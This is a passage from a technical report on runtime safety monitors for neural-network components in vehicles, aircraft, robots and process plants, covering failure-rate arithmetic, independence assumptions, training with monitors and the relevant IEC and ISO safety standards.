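Betting the maximum at every step makes the stake equal to the current score divided by the starting score, which can hide a dangerous rise. If the score falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.5, the stake is only 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Cao and colleagues' adaptive version stops betting while recent changes show the score falling. If it then bet the maximum throughout the climb, its stake would reach 0.5 / 0.02 = 25 and set off the alarm.

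The team compared the two versions on simulated systems, with 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting points:

| Certificate | Measure | Largest bet every time | Adaptive bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, system 1 | Highest alarm rate from any starting point | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Valid, system 2 | Highest alarm rate from any starting point | 0% | 0% |
| System 2 after an added disturbance made the certificate invalid | Starting points with an alarm rate above 5% | 18.1% | 82.1% |
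| Invalid from the start, system 3 | Starting points with an alarm rate above 5% | 24.0% | 79.0% |

The adaptive monitor is better at detecting a bad certificate, but a bad certificate does not always mean danger. With a more cautious alarm setting, it raised an alarm in 47 per cent of the runs with the disturbance, although none of those runs became unsafe. Each alarm correctly indicated a bad certificate, but stopping the system in response would have been spurious.

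Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a robot arm performing three household tasks, such as opening a drawer. They introduced six faults, including rotated movement commands and a constant force on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. An alarm locked the arm's brakes. Unsafe runs fell from 83 to 19 out of 180, and the monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault. Some of the remaining failures happened within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

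The team had chosen a setting that raises alarms early, with a proven false-alarm limit of about 27 per cent. With the standard setting, which has a limit of 10 per cent, 40 runs became unsafe. The proof limits how often the monitor raises a false alarm but not how often it misses a danger, and a limit on missed dangers would be more useful for a safety argument.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and uncertain answers

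Many other monitors detect signs that a network may be wrong. One common type checks whether an input resembles the training data. For example, developers can train an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. If it is trained on pictures of ordinary roads, it should reconstruct a dry street well and a flooded one badly. A large difference between the original and the reconstruction triggers an alarm.

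The autoencoder may not have learned the same features as the network it monitors, even if both were trained on the same images. It may then accept an image as familiar even though the network gets that image wrong. Some monitors instead record which neurons inside the monitored network are active on training images and flag unusual patterns. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer of neurons to monitor, because the best choice varies with the data.

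Another approach is to estimate the network's uncertainty. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, the computer runs the network several times on one image, each time with randomly chosen neurons switched off. Distance estimates of 29, 30 and 31 metres suggest a stable answer, whereas 12, 30 and 45 metres suggest that the car should slow down. An *ensemble* compares the answers of several separately trained networks in the same way. With either method, the answers can agree and still be wrong, especially if all the networks learned from the same flawed data.

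Repeated runs also take time. If one run takes 30 milliseconds, 20 runs in sequence take 0.6 seconds, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels more than 8 metres. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that uncertainty methods are still either too slow or too unreliable for safety-critical use, although they expect this could change soon.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) combines predictive uncertainty with a check adapted from satellite navigation. A GPS receiver often has signals from more satellites than it needs, so it can test whether they are all consistent with one position. The landing system similarly tests whether the features its network detects in an image are consistent with one aircraft position. This should reveal a single misplaced feature, but it may not help if the network mistakes a parallel taxiway for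 the runway, because the features could then all be wrong but consistent with each other.

A monitor can also learn to predict the danger directly, which avoids alarms about harmless errors. Sharifi and colleagues' monitor for the taxiing aircraft forecasts how far the aircraft will be from the centreline over the next few moments, using the network's recent outputs and conditions such as cloud cover. It produces a range of possible distances and raises an alarm if the upper end exceeds the limit. If the limit is 5 metres, for example, a middle forecast of 4.2 metres with an upper end of 5.3 triggers an alarm. Sharifi and colleagues found the method effective in simulations of taxiing and driving, but the forecaster is itself a neural network.

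### Unfamiliar inputs are not the same as errors

Researchers have often tested monitors on their ability to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Ferreira and colleagues object that a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, a point that Joris Guérin and others among them had made in earlier work. Suppose that a network classifies 1,000 images with these results:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
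|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 873 | 27 |
| Unfamiliar images | 60 | 40 |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would score 100 per cent on a benchmark of such images. Here it would reject all 100 unfamiliar images, catching 40 of the 67 errors (60 per cent) but also rejecting 60 correct answers.

Errors on familiar images are common enough to matter. Ferreira and colleagues report that the best classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, was wrong on about 9 per cent of ordinary test images. They also report that monitors based on a network's confidence scores have shown promise at detecting unfamiliar and altered images, but seem to do worse at detecting the network's errors.

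Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for such trade-offs. *Safety gain* is the hazard that the monitor removes, *residual hazard* is what remains, and *availability cost* is the useful work lost to its interventions. If every missed error counts equally, the perfect detector in the example has a safety gain of 40 per 1,000 images, a residual hazard of 27 and an availability cost of 60. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement is less serious than missing one in the road, however, so the designers have to weight the errors. The results apply only to the network and conditions tested, so they may not hold after developers retrain the network.

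Monitors have performed much worse in independent tests than in the papers that introduced them. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets containing new kinds of object, noise, anomalies, changed conditions and deliberate attacks, and found them "no more accurate than a random monitor". That study is five years old and covered only three methods, but the 2025 survey still found conflicting results and could not determine which methods work best.

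Even a fairly accurate monitor can raise too many false alarms. Researchers often report the share of errors that a monitor catches when it accepts 95 per cent of correct outputs. Suppose a monitor catches 80 per cent of errors at this setting, and the network is wrong on 1 per cent of images. In 10,000 images, or about 17 minutes at ten images a second, the monitor catches 80 errors, misses 20 and raises 495 false alarms. Designers could reduce the false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row, but this would delay the response to a real error.

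### Analysing a learned monitor

A learned monitor may miss a danger, raise an alarm too late, or raise one without cause. These kinds of mistakes are easy to list, but nobody can list the images that trigger them, either for the monitor or for the component it watches. A second monitor would need the same analysis. The Simplex architecture has the same problem if its switching rule is learned. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) reports that a learned rule performed better than one designed by engineers, but the proof of safety depends on being able to check that rule.

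A learned monitor can still reduce accidents if it tends to fail on different inputs from the component it watches. Testing can give evidence that it does, but not the guarantee that a conventional monitor provides when its conditions hold.

The harm a learned monitor can do depends on its authority. If it can only add to a simple distance monitor's braking, a missed danger leaves the car with the protection it already had, though a false alarm may cause a rear-end collision. If it can also cancel the simple monitor's braking, one wrong output can remove that protection. Cofer's taxiing system included a monitor that checked whether camera images resembled the network's training data, but used it only to let the aircraft resume after a temporary slowdown or halt. The three conventional monitors still measured the aircraft's distance from the centreline and could stop it again.

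## Can the failure figures for the component and its monitor be combined?

Even a well-designed monitor lets some accidents through, and whoever approves the vehicle will want to know how many. The obvious calculation multiplies two figures that engineers can measure separately:

accident rate = hazard rate × (1 − coverage)

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) argue in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* that a monitor's coverage, the share of hazards it handles, depends on which hazards the controller creates. They therefore call "illusory" the attractive solution of measuring coverage thoroughly in simulation and then, after each retraining, measuring only the controller's new hazard rate. If a learned controller creates a hazard once in 1,000 hours and the monitor handles 99 per cent of hazards, multiplying the figures predicts an accident about once in 100,000 hours, but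 retraining could change the 99 per cent as well as the hazard rate.

### Hazards of different kinds

A monitor that brakes reliably for a parked lorry may do little about a cyclist who comes round a corner. The calculation therefore has to give each kind of hazard its own rate h and coverage c, and add up the results:

accident rate = h₁(1 − c₁) + h₂(1 − c₂) + …

Suppose there are only two kinds, easy hazards with a coverage of 0.99 and hard ones with a coverage of 0.3. The table compares two versions of a controller over the same distance:

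| | Old controller | Improved controller |
|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 100, leading to 1.0 accidents | 10, leading to 0.1 accidents |
| Hard hazards | 5, leading to 3.5 accidents | 8, leading to 5.6 accidents |
| Total | 105 hazards, 4.5 accidents | 18 hazards, 5.7 accidents |
| Overall coverage | 96% | 68% |

The improved controller creates 83 per cent fewer hazards, but the car has 27 per cent more accidents, even though the monitor has not changed. Each hard hazard causes as many accidents as 70 easy ones, so the three extra hard hazards cause more accidents than training prevented by removing 90 easy ones. An engineer who reused the monitor's old coverage of 96 per cent would expect 0.8 accidents from the new version, but it has 5.7.

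Coverage can fall even when the expected number of accidents also falls. If the new version created 10 easy hazards and only 3 hard ones, coverage would still fall, to 83 per cent, but the expected number of accidents would drop to 2.2.

The simple formula gives the right answer if every kind of hazard has the same coverage, or if retraining leaves the mixture unchanged. An engineer who can't show either could apply the worst coverage, 0.3, to all 18 hazards. That gives 12.6 accidents, a safe overestimate but more than twice the true figure. This method also requires a list of the kinds of hazard, and a retrained controller may create a kind that nobody has listed.

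### Five versions of one controller

Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They trained one neural network by trial and error to do everything from perception to steering and braking, and saved it at five points during training. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, used conventional software and a simulated lidar to track obstacles. It braked if the car was too close to an obstacle for their relative speed.

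Each version of the controller drove in 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The team recorded each run without the monitor, then replayed the recording with the monitor running. If they had instead repeated the drives with the monitor on, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. During the replay, the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, and any earlier alert counted as a false alarm.

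Training helped overall. In the lightest traffic, the first version crashed 0.95 times per kilometre without the monitor and the fifth 0.29 times. Coverage fell from 76 to 57 per cent, but the crash rate with the monitor still dropped by almost half. The surprise came from comparing the two best controllers, the second and fifth versions:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
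|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice as many pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice as many vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second when both ran without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both ran with it. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the fifth version's crash rate without the monitor and the monitor's coverage for the second version predict 0.107 crashes per kilometre. The actual rate was 0.174, so reusing the old coverage understated it by 39 per cent.

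Since a run could contain only one crash, each version could crash at most 600 times at each traffic level. A rough calculation suggests that the drop in coverage is much too large to be chance, but that the 18 per cent difference could be chance on its own. The fifth version did worse with the monitor at all four levels, which strengthens the evidence. However, all five versions came from the same training, so training again might have given different results. The study shows that the remaining hazards were harder for the monitor, but not what they were, because it did not sort the crashes by kind.

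The car that Terrosi and colleagues simulated was immature and crashed every few kilometres, and they do not expect their figures to apply to real vehicles. They offer the experiment as proof that the effect exists, but say it does not show whether such surprises are common or rare. They ignored crash severity, and their monitor could prevent crashes but not cause them. A real monitor's spurious actions can also cause crashes, and the false-alarm rate doubled between the first and fifth versions at the two levels with more vehicles. A controller that learned bold but safe manoeuvres could provoke more of these spurious actions.

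In 2022 the team found no earlier study of how improving a learned component affects its monitor. Repeating the experiment with a more mature controller would be the most useful next step, but none of the later work discussed below does this. Until someone does, the team's advice is sound. A company should assess the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller, although this takes much more work than testing them separately.

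### Giving a neural network a probability of failure

Even the corrected sum requires a failure rate for the learned component. A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same image, so its probability of failure depends on how often it encounters images it gets wrong. If it misreads all wet signs and no others, and 3 per cent of the signs it encounters are wet, it fails on 3 per cent of signs. The same network would fail more often at a rainier airport.

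*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses such a probability in a fault tree. Its example is a system that warns pilots if they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images, and the system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six.

The pilots are still expected to see the sign themselves, so the safety assessment rates a faulty warning as a minor problem and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree divides this allowance among the parts of the system, and the sign detector's share is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

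Pai then works back to the accuracy that the network needs on a single image. The system misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If p is the probability of missing it in one image, and the misses are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

P = Σ C(12, m) pᵐ (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, for m = 7 to 12

where C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of 12. At p = 0.124, P just reaches the allowance. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, which gives P = 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the allowance. A network that misses one sign in ten in single images would thus seem to be good enough for a system that may miss only one in 5,000.

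### Why independence matters so much

The improvement from one in ten to better than one in 5,000 comes entirely from assuming that the misses are independent. A simpler case shows the effect. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 10 per cent of frames, and the car is in danger if it misses five in a row:

| How the misses occur | Probability of missing five in a row |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000 |
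| One pedestrian in 100 is invisible to the detector, and other misses are independent | About 1 in 100 |
| The detector sees a pedestrian in every frame or in none | 1 in 10 |

The detector misses 10 per cent of frames in all three rows. In the middle row, a small group of pedestrians, perhaps those in dark clothes at night, accounts for nearly all the danger. The first row is the least realistic, because successive frames show the same person in the same light a fraction of a second apart.

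If the sign detector's misses were fully shared across successive images, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times its allowance. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting a requirement, but not for checking whether the finished system meets its allowance, which needs tests on real sequences of images. This is a reasonable way to give developers a target. But because the images are not independent, a network could comfortably meet the requirement for single images while the system missed signs far too often.

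Pai calculates that at least 26,393 independent images are needed to estimate the network's error rate closely enough. With 12 images per sign, about 2,200 approaches to a sign would supply that many, but the images would not be independent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system misses no more than one sign in 5,000, a tester would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

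The same problem arises between a component and its monitor, even if they share no equipment. Suppose that a car spends 10 per cent of its time in fog:

| | Clear weather (90%) | Fog (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller misses a pedestrian | 1% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Monitor misses a pedestrian | 1% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Both miss, if independent within each type of weather | 0.01% | 10% | 1.0% |

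Multiplying the two averages gives 0.17 per cent, or about one pedestrian in 580. The correct figure is 1.0 per cent, or about one in 100. The fog makes both systems fail on the same occasions, although neither affects the other. Calculating the figures separately for each type of weather removes the error in this example, and the same method would work for any shared condition that the engineers know about and can measure.

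### Estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating a learned component's reliability in this way. Engineers divide the operating domain into situations, such as combinations of weather and time of day. They run the component in *shadow mode*, in which the computer records its outputs but does not act on them, and count successes and failures in each situation. With the usual settings, the estimated success rate is

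(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

so a situation with no data starts at 50 per cent and moves away from it as evidence comes in. The method also reports the uncertainty of each estimate, which shrinks as the number of trials grows.

The team tried this on a neural network that detects objects in road images. These are some of the results for people:

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated success rate |
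|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The overall figure looks precise because it comes from so many people, but it does not show that the rate is much lower in fog. The sample has only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, so the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45 per cent, which is still well below the overall figure. A company could respond by collecting more images in fog or by keeping the car off the road in those conditions.

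The estimates depend on how accurately each situation is labelled. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of the clear-day evidence, the estimate for fog rose visibly. On their figures, wrongly adding 1 per cent of the clear-day people to the fog group would raise the fog estimate from 25 to about 51 per cent. A situation may also contain both easy and hard cases, such as an unobstructed pedestrian and one half hidden by a parked car, and then the problem of averages returns within it.

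So far, the method covers one component at a time, and the team leaves combining several for future work. The fog example suggests that engineers would need two figures for each situation: how often the controller creates a hazard, and how well the monitor handles the hazards that this controller creates there. Dividing the driving into more situations makes the first figure more accurate but leaves fewer hazards in each one for measuring the second.

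*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) updates the risk estimate while the vehicle is moving. The paper simulates a convoy in which automated vehicles follow a human driver and a neural network reads the speed-limit signs. A tool called SafeML compares the colours in each image with those in the training images for the sign the network reported, and flags the image if they differ too much. A *Bayesian network*, a model in which the probability of each condition depends on other conditions, then combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors.

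Without SafeML, "fully safe" was the most likely state in the model, at 42 per cent, whenever the vehicle kept to the speed limit the network had read, even if the network had misread the sign. With a SafeML flag, the most likely state was a critical failure of the learned component, at 42 or 54 per cent depending on the vehicle's speed, and the vehicle switched to a more cautious mode.

This is a better way to combine evidence than multiplying two fixed figures, because the model can represent a shared cause such as bad light. But the study does not provide a failure rate for a safety argument. It lists only ten cases with SafeML. SafeML flagged eight, including two in which the network had read the sign correctly. The team also reports that SafeML sometimes missed errors, but not how often. Six of the eight flagged cases had identical probabilities, although they involved different signs.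 The 54 per cent therefore reflects the values built into the model, and nobody has shown that the sign reader fails in about half of such cases.

### How much testing a failure rate requires

Engineers could avoid combining any figures by testing the complete vehicle until they knew its accident rate. If accidents occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the accident-free time needed for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than λ:

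T = 3.0 / λ

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Accident-free hours | One vehicle running continuously | 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

A single accident during the test raises the required amount of testing from 3.0/λ to about 4.7/λ. The second row gives the lowest failure rate that HSE lets a company claim for a control system with no safety role. A fleet could do enough testing to demonstrate that rate, but nowhere near enough to demonstrate the rate in the last row. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) makes the same point about aircraft. If a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testing 10,000 copies would take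 an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

Such rates are not excessively strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a system with 10⁻⁹ failures per hour still has about a one in ten chance of failing somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and a large aircraft has many such systems.

Fixing the faults that testing reveals does not solve the problem, because the most frequent faults show up first. In a command and control program described by Littlewood and Strigini, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli studied six experimental programs, assuming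 that the improvement seen in early testing would continue. They estimated that even with tests running a thousand times faster than real use, it would take between 19 and 66 years to find the last fault that had to be fixed for each program to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini therefore argue that the only way to be confident in a fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Retraining changes far more of a network than a normal fix changes of a program, so there is even less reason to count the old version's test hours toward the new one. A company that retrains every month and tests with 100 vehicles could not complete the hours needed for the 10⁻⁵ row before the next version replaced the one being tested.

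Separate figures are appealing because they would require much less testing. To demonstrate an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly, the company needs 30 million accident-free hours of driving. If it could instead show that the controller creates no more than one hazard in 1,000 hours, and that the monitor fails on no more than one hazard in 10,000, it would need only 3,000 hours of driving and 30,000 hazards handled without failure.

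At one hazard in 1,000 hours, however, the controller would take 30 million hours to produce those 30,000 hazards, exactly as long as the direct test. The company saves time only if it stages the hazards artificially or reuses ones from earlier versions. It then has to show that they resemble the hazards that the current controller creates, the assumption that failed in the CARLA experiment.

### Can testing show that two failures are independent?

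Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks. One proposal was to have separate teams write several versions of a program to the same specification, and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli work through an example with three versions that run once a second, each with a one in a million chance of failing on each run. The system fails if at least two versions are wrong at once:

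- If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.
- If they do not, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻².

The difference is a factor of about a million, and testing cannot determine where in that range the true value is. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers must show that no two versions fail together more often than that. Such joint failures are as rare as the system failures, which were already too rare to measure.

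Direct evidence against independence also comes from an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People working separately can find the same parts of a problem difficult.

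Separate development can still be worthwhile. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using several versions brings some gain in reliability over using one. But it is a mistake to calculate that gain as if the versions failed independently. The same caution applies to neural networks that share training data. A lidar monitor and a camera network have less in common, but as the fog example showed, the same situations can still be difficult for both.

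### A monitor that might be perfect

One way to combine the figures without assuming independent failures is to use a monitor so simple that it may contain no faults. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby developed the idea for safety systems with one complex channel and one simple one. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the resulting formula as pure arithmetic that any engineer can do.

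Applied to a controller and monitor, the reasoning is that a perfect monitor handles every hazard, whatever kind it is. If the monitor is imperfect, the engineer assumes the worst, that it handles none. If h is the hazard rate and q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, then

accident rate ≤ h × q

If a hazard occurs every 1,000 hours (h = 10⁻³ per hour) and there is a 1 per cent chance that the monitor is imperfect (q = 0.01), the accident rate is at most h × q = 10⁻⁵ per hour. This resembles the formula at the start, but q replaces 1 − coverage and does not depend on the mixture of hazards. Retraining the controller can change h, which engineers can remeasure fairly quickly, but it cannot introduce a fault into the monitor.

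The result is an average over two very different possibilities: a 99 per cent chance that the monitor prevents every accident, and a 1 per cent chance that the accident rate is as high as one in 1,000 hours for every car in the fleet at once. The 1 per cent is a judgement based on proofs, reviews and tests, since nobody can count how many monitors of this design are perfect. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the chance of a faulty monitor is unrelated to the hazard rate. If companies that build poor controllers also tend to build faulty monitors, the result is too low.

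The method suits a boiler cut-out or a reactor trip better than a car. A perfect monitor would have to handle every hazard that any version of the controller could create, and no braking system can stop for a pedestrian who steps out too close to the car. The CARLA monitor missed about a quarter of the crashes even with the controllers that suited it best. Engineers might still use the formula for a narrower hazard, such as hitting a stationary obstacle on a dry road below a certain speed, and calculate the risk from other hazards separately.

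*Design for Validation*, a paper on digital avionics, gives the same advice more generally. It recommends designing a system so that its reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can determine accurately. The tendency of a controller and its monitor to fail together is one such quantity.

### Training with the monitor switched on

In the CARLA experiment, the controller never encountered the monitor during training. Terrosi and colleagues left open whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make coverage fall further. The earlier example, with 100 easy hazards and 5 hard ones, shows that it could go either way:

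| What the controller learns | Easy hazards | Hard hazards | Coverage | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 100 | 5 | 96% | 4.5 |
| To avoid everything the monitor reacts to | 0 | 5 | 30% | 3.5 |
| To leave the braking to the monitor | 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 13.5 |

In the second row, the controller gets a penalty whenever the monitor intervenes. It learns to avoid the hazards the monitor can detect, so those that remain are mostly ones the monitor cannot handle. Coverage falls sharply, although the car is somewhat safer. In the third row, the controller gets no penalty and learns that it can drive straight at obstacles because the monitor will stop it. Coverage improves, but the number of accidents triples. Coverage alone is therefore a poor way to judge such training.

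*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) compares 880 controllers trained by trial and error in 88 set-ups. Some of those trained with a monitor came to depend on it, as in the third row. The two set-ups most effective at producing safe controllers both used penalties, and the design of the reward generally mattered more than keeping the controller safe while it learned.

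How the controller will be used determines whether its dependence on the monitor is a problem. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that a controller may perform badly without the monitor it trained with, but treats this as harmless if the monitor stays on. That is reasonable for performance. For safety, however, the controller and monitor no longer provide two layers of protection, because if the monitor fails, the system is left with a controller that never learned to operate without it.

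*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives an extreme example of how often a monitor can intervene. It describes controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. In one comparison, the researchers fixed the waiting time for a controller balancing a pendulum, and the monitor then intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps. A monitor that acts this often is effectively controlling the system, so engineers would have to rate it by failures per hour instead of failures per demand.

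More recent work has concentrated on getting the controller and monitor to work well together:

- *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports a proof that training and operating with the same monitor costs nothing in long-run performance.
- In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot controllers that trained with their monitors learned tactics that avoided unnecessary interventions.
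- *FAITH* (2026) found that controllers performed worse at their tasks, and were slightly less safe, if their training left out the monitor's effect on their actions.

These are good reasons to train with the monitor on, particularly if it would otherwise intervene too often. But the results concern task performance and overall safety, and do not show how coverage changes for different kinds of hazard. The proof also requires the same monitor in training and in use. A company that later replaces the monitor may have to retrain the controller too.

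Alarms can also supply training data after a system enters service. Cao and colleagues suggest updating the learned safety certificate and the controller with data from runs in which their monitor raises an alarm. They point out that repeated testing and retraining cannot guarantee that the updated certificate holds everywhere when the surroundings vary at random. Training on alarms also has the bias described in the second row, because hazards that the monitor misses never enter the training data.

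A company could measure this bias by keeping some hazards out of training, as developers already do with test images. For example, it could stage 1,000 hazards of each kind, including kinds that the monitor handles badly, and use none of them to train the controller. If a new version of the controller creates fewer hazards overall but does no better on those kinds, the engineers will know that the old coverage figure no longer applies, without waiting for accidents to show it.

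## What do standards and regulators accept?

A company that wants to use a learned component usually has to persuade a regulator or an independent assessor that the component is safe, typically by following a published standard. The main safety standards cover hardware and hand-written programs. Committees are now extending them to learned components, but several of the new documents were still drafts in late 2026.

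### Process plants limit the credit for a controller

Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern safety systems in process plants. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to the process industry. Both grade safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function that acts on demand reduces the frequency of an accident by a factor of 10 to 100, and a SIL 2 function by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

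A learned controller need not meet these grades if the plant claims little credit for it. HSE's limit of one failure per 100,000 hours is part of this approach. IEC 61511 also limits the credit for protective functions inside the control system, such as alarms and interlocks. Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* gives the maximum as two layers of protection with a combined risk reduction of 100. According to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, only one layer counts if the control system itself starts the dangerous event, which leaves a risk reduction of 10.

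Suppose a learned controller can overheat a chemical vessel, and the company wants this to cause an explosion no more than once in 10,000 years. The calculation runs as follows:

1. At the lowest rate the company may claim, 10⁻⁵ per hour, the controller overheats the vessel 0.088 times a year.
2. A separate interlock in the control system divides this by 10, giving 0.0088.
3. The target is 0.0001 a year, so the safety system has to supply a further factor of 88, which a SIL 1 function can do.

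If retraining doubles the rate at which the controller overheats the vessel, the required risk reduction factor rises to 175 and the plant needs a SIL 2 function. The company also has to justify the failure rate it claims, and demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour by testing alone would take one plant 34 years. A company that retrains its controller every few months would do better to claim a higher failure rate and pay for a stronger safety system.

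The second edition requires periodic assessments throughout the safety system's life, and any change to that system must meet the standard. Retraining the controller changes the demands on the safety system but not the system itself, so a company that reviews only changes to safety equipment could miss it.

These limits are still current, because the main part of the document set that IEC (2026) sells as "61511:2026" is the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment. For protective functions below the IEC 61511 threshold, Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03* describes a voluntary American standard that encourages companies to inventory them honestly. The inventory would include many of a control system's alarms and interlocks.

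### IEC 61508 divides AI into classes

The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes three uses of AI. AI can be part of a safety function, control equipment surrounded by conventional safety functions, or help design safety functions.

The report also divides AI technology into classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. Class II needs additional methods to supply the missing evidence, and engineers can identify them. For class III, nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods. A small feedwater network with provable properties would probably fall into class I or II, while a network that interprets street scenes for a car is closer to class III.

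The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes. The British Standards Institution (BSI) circulated the draft of Part 1 as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. This draft applies on its own to class I software, and to class II software in combination with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not mention class III software, although it allows safety integrity levels (SILs) for the hardware that runs any of the three classes. The draft of Part 3, on software, is less clear, because BSI's garbled scope line names all three classes without explaining how to treat class III. Neither draft's scope gives a company with a class III network a clear way to obtain a SIL for it.

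The final text leaves most of the detail to other documents. IEC (2026) summarizes the AI material in Part 1 as a clarification of scope, with references to outside guidance. Two changes in the software part matter more for learned components. According to IEC (2026), it moves software failure analysis from the safety assessment to the design of the software's architecture, when a designer can still add a monitor or separate two functions. It also adds requirements for *regression testing*, in which engineers repeat earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has become worse. For a learned component, they would need to do this after every retraining.

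Voting on the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had not published it by mid-November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

TS 22440 covers the same three uses as the technical report. The earlier report only described methods, but DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes the first part of TS 22440 as setting requirements. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If the specification appears after the new edition of IEC 61508, companies with class II software will for a time have to meet unfinished requirements.

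### Road vehicles have a separate standard for hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, covers hazards that arise when a car's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. It strongly recommends a method that works forwards from failures, such as FMEA, at every grade. At C and D it also recommends one that works backwards from hazards, such as a fault tree.

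It also lets designers divide a requirement between independent parts. A monitor can meet grade D while the controller follows only ordinary quality management. A carmaker can therefore use a learned controller without proving the network to grade D, as long as the monitor can keep the car safe by itself and does not depend on the network.

The standard is of limited help with accidents in which nothing has broken. In the Tempe crash, investigators found no failed sensor or brake. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that come from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse. It divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers look for conditions that trigger hazardous behavior, test the car in the hazardous situations they have found, and then gather evidence that those they have not found are rare enough. They keep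 collecting evidence after the car goes on sale.

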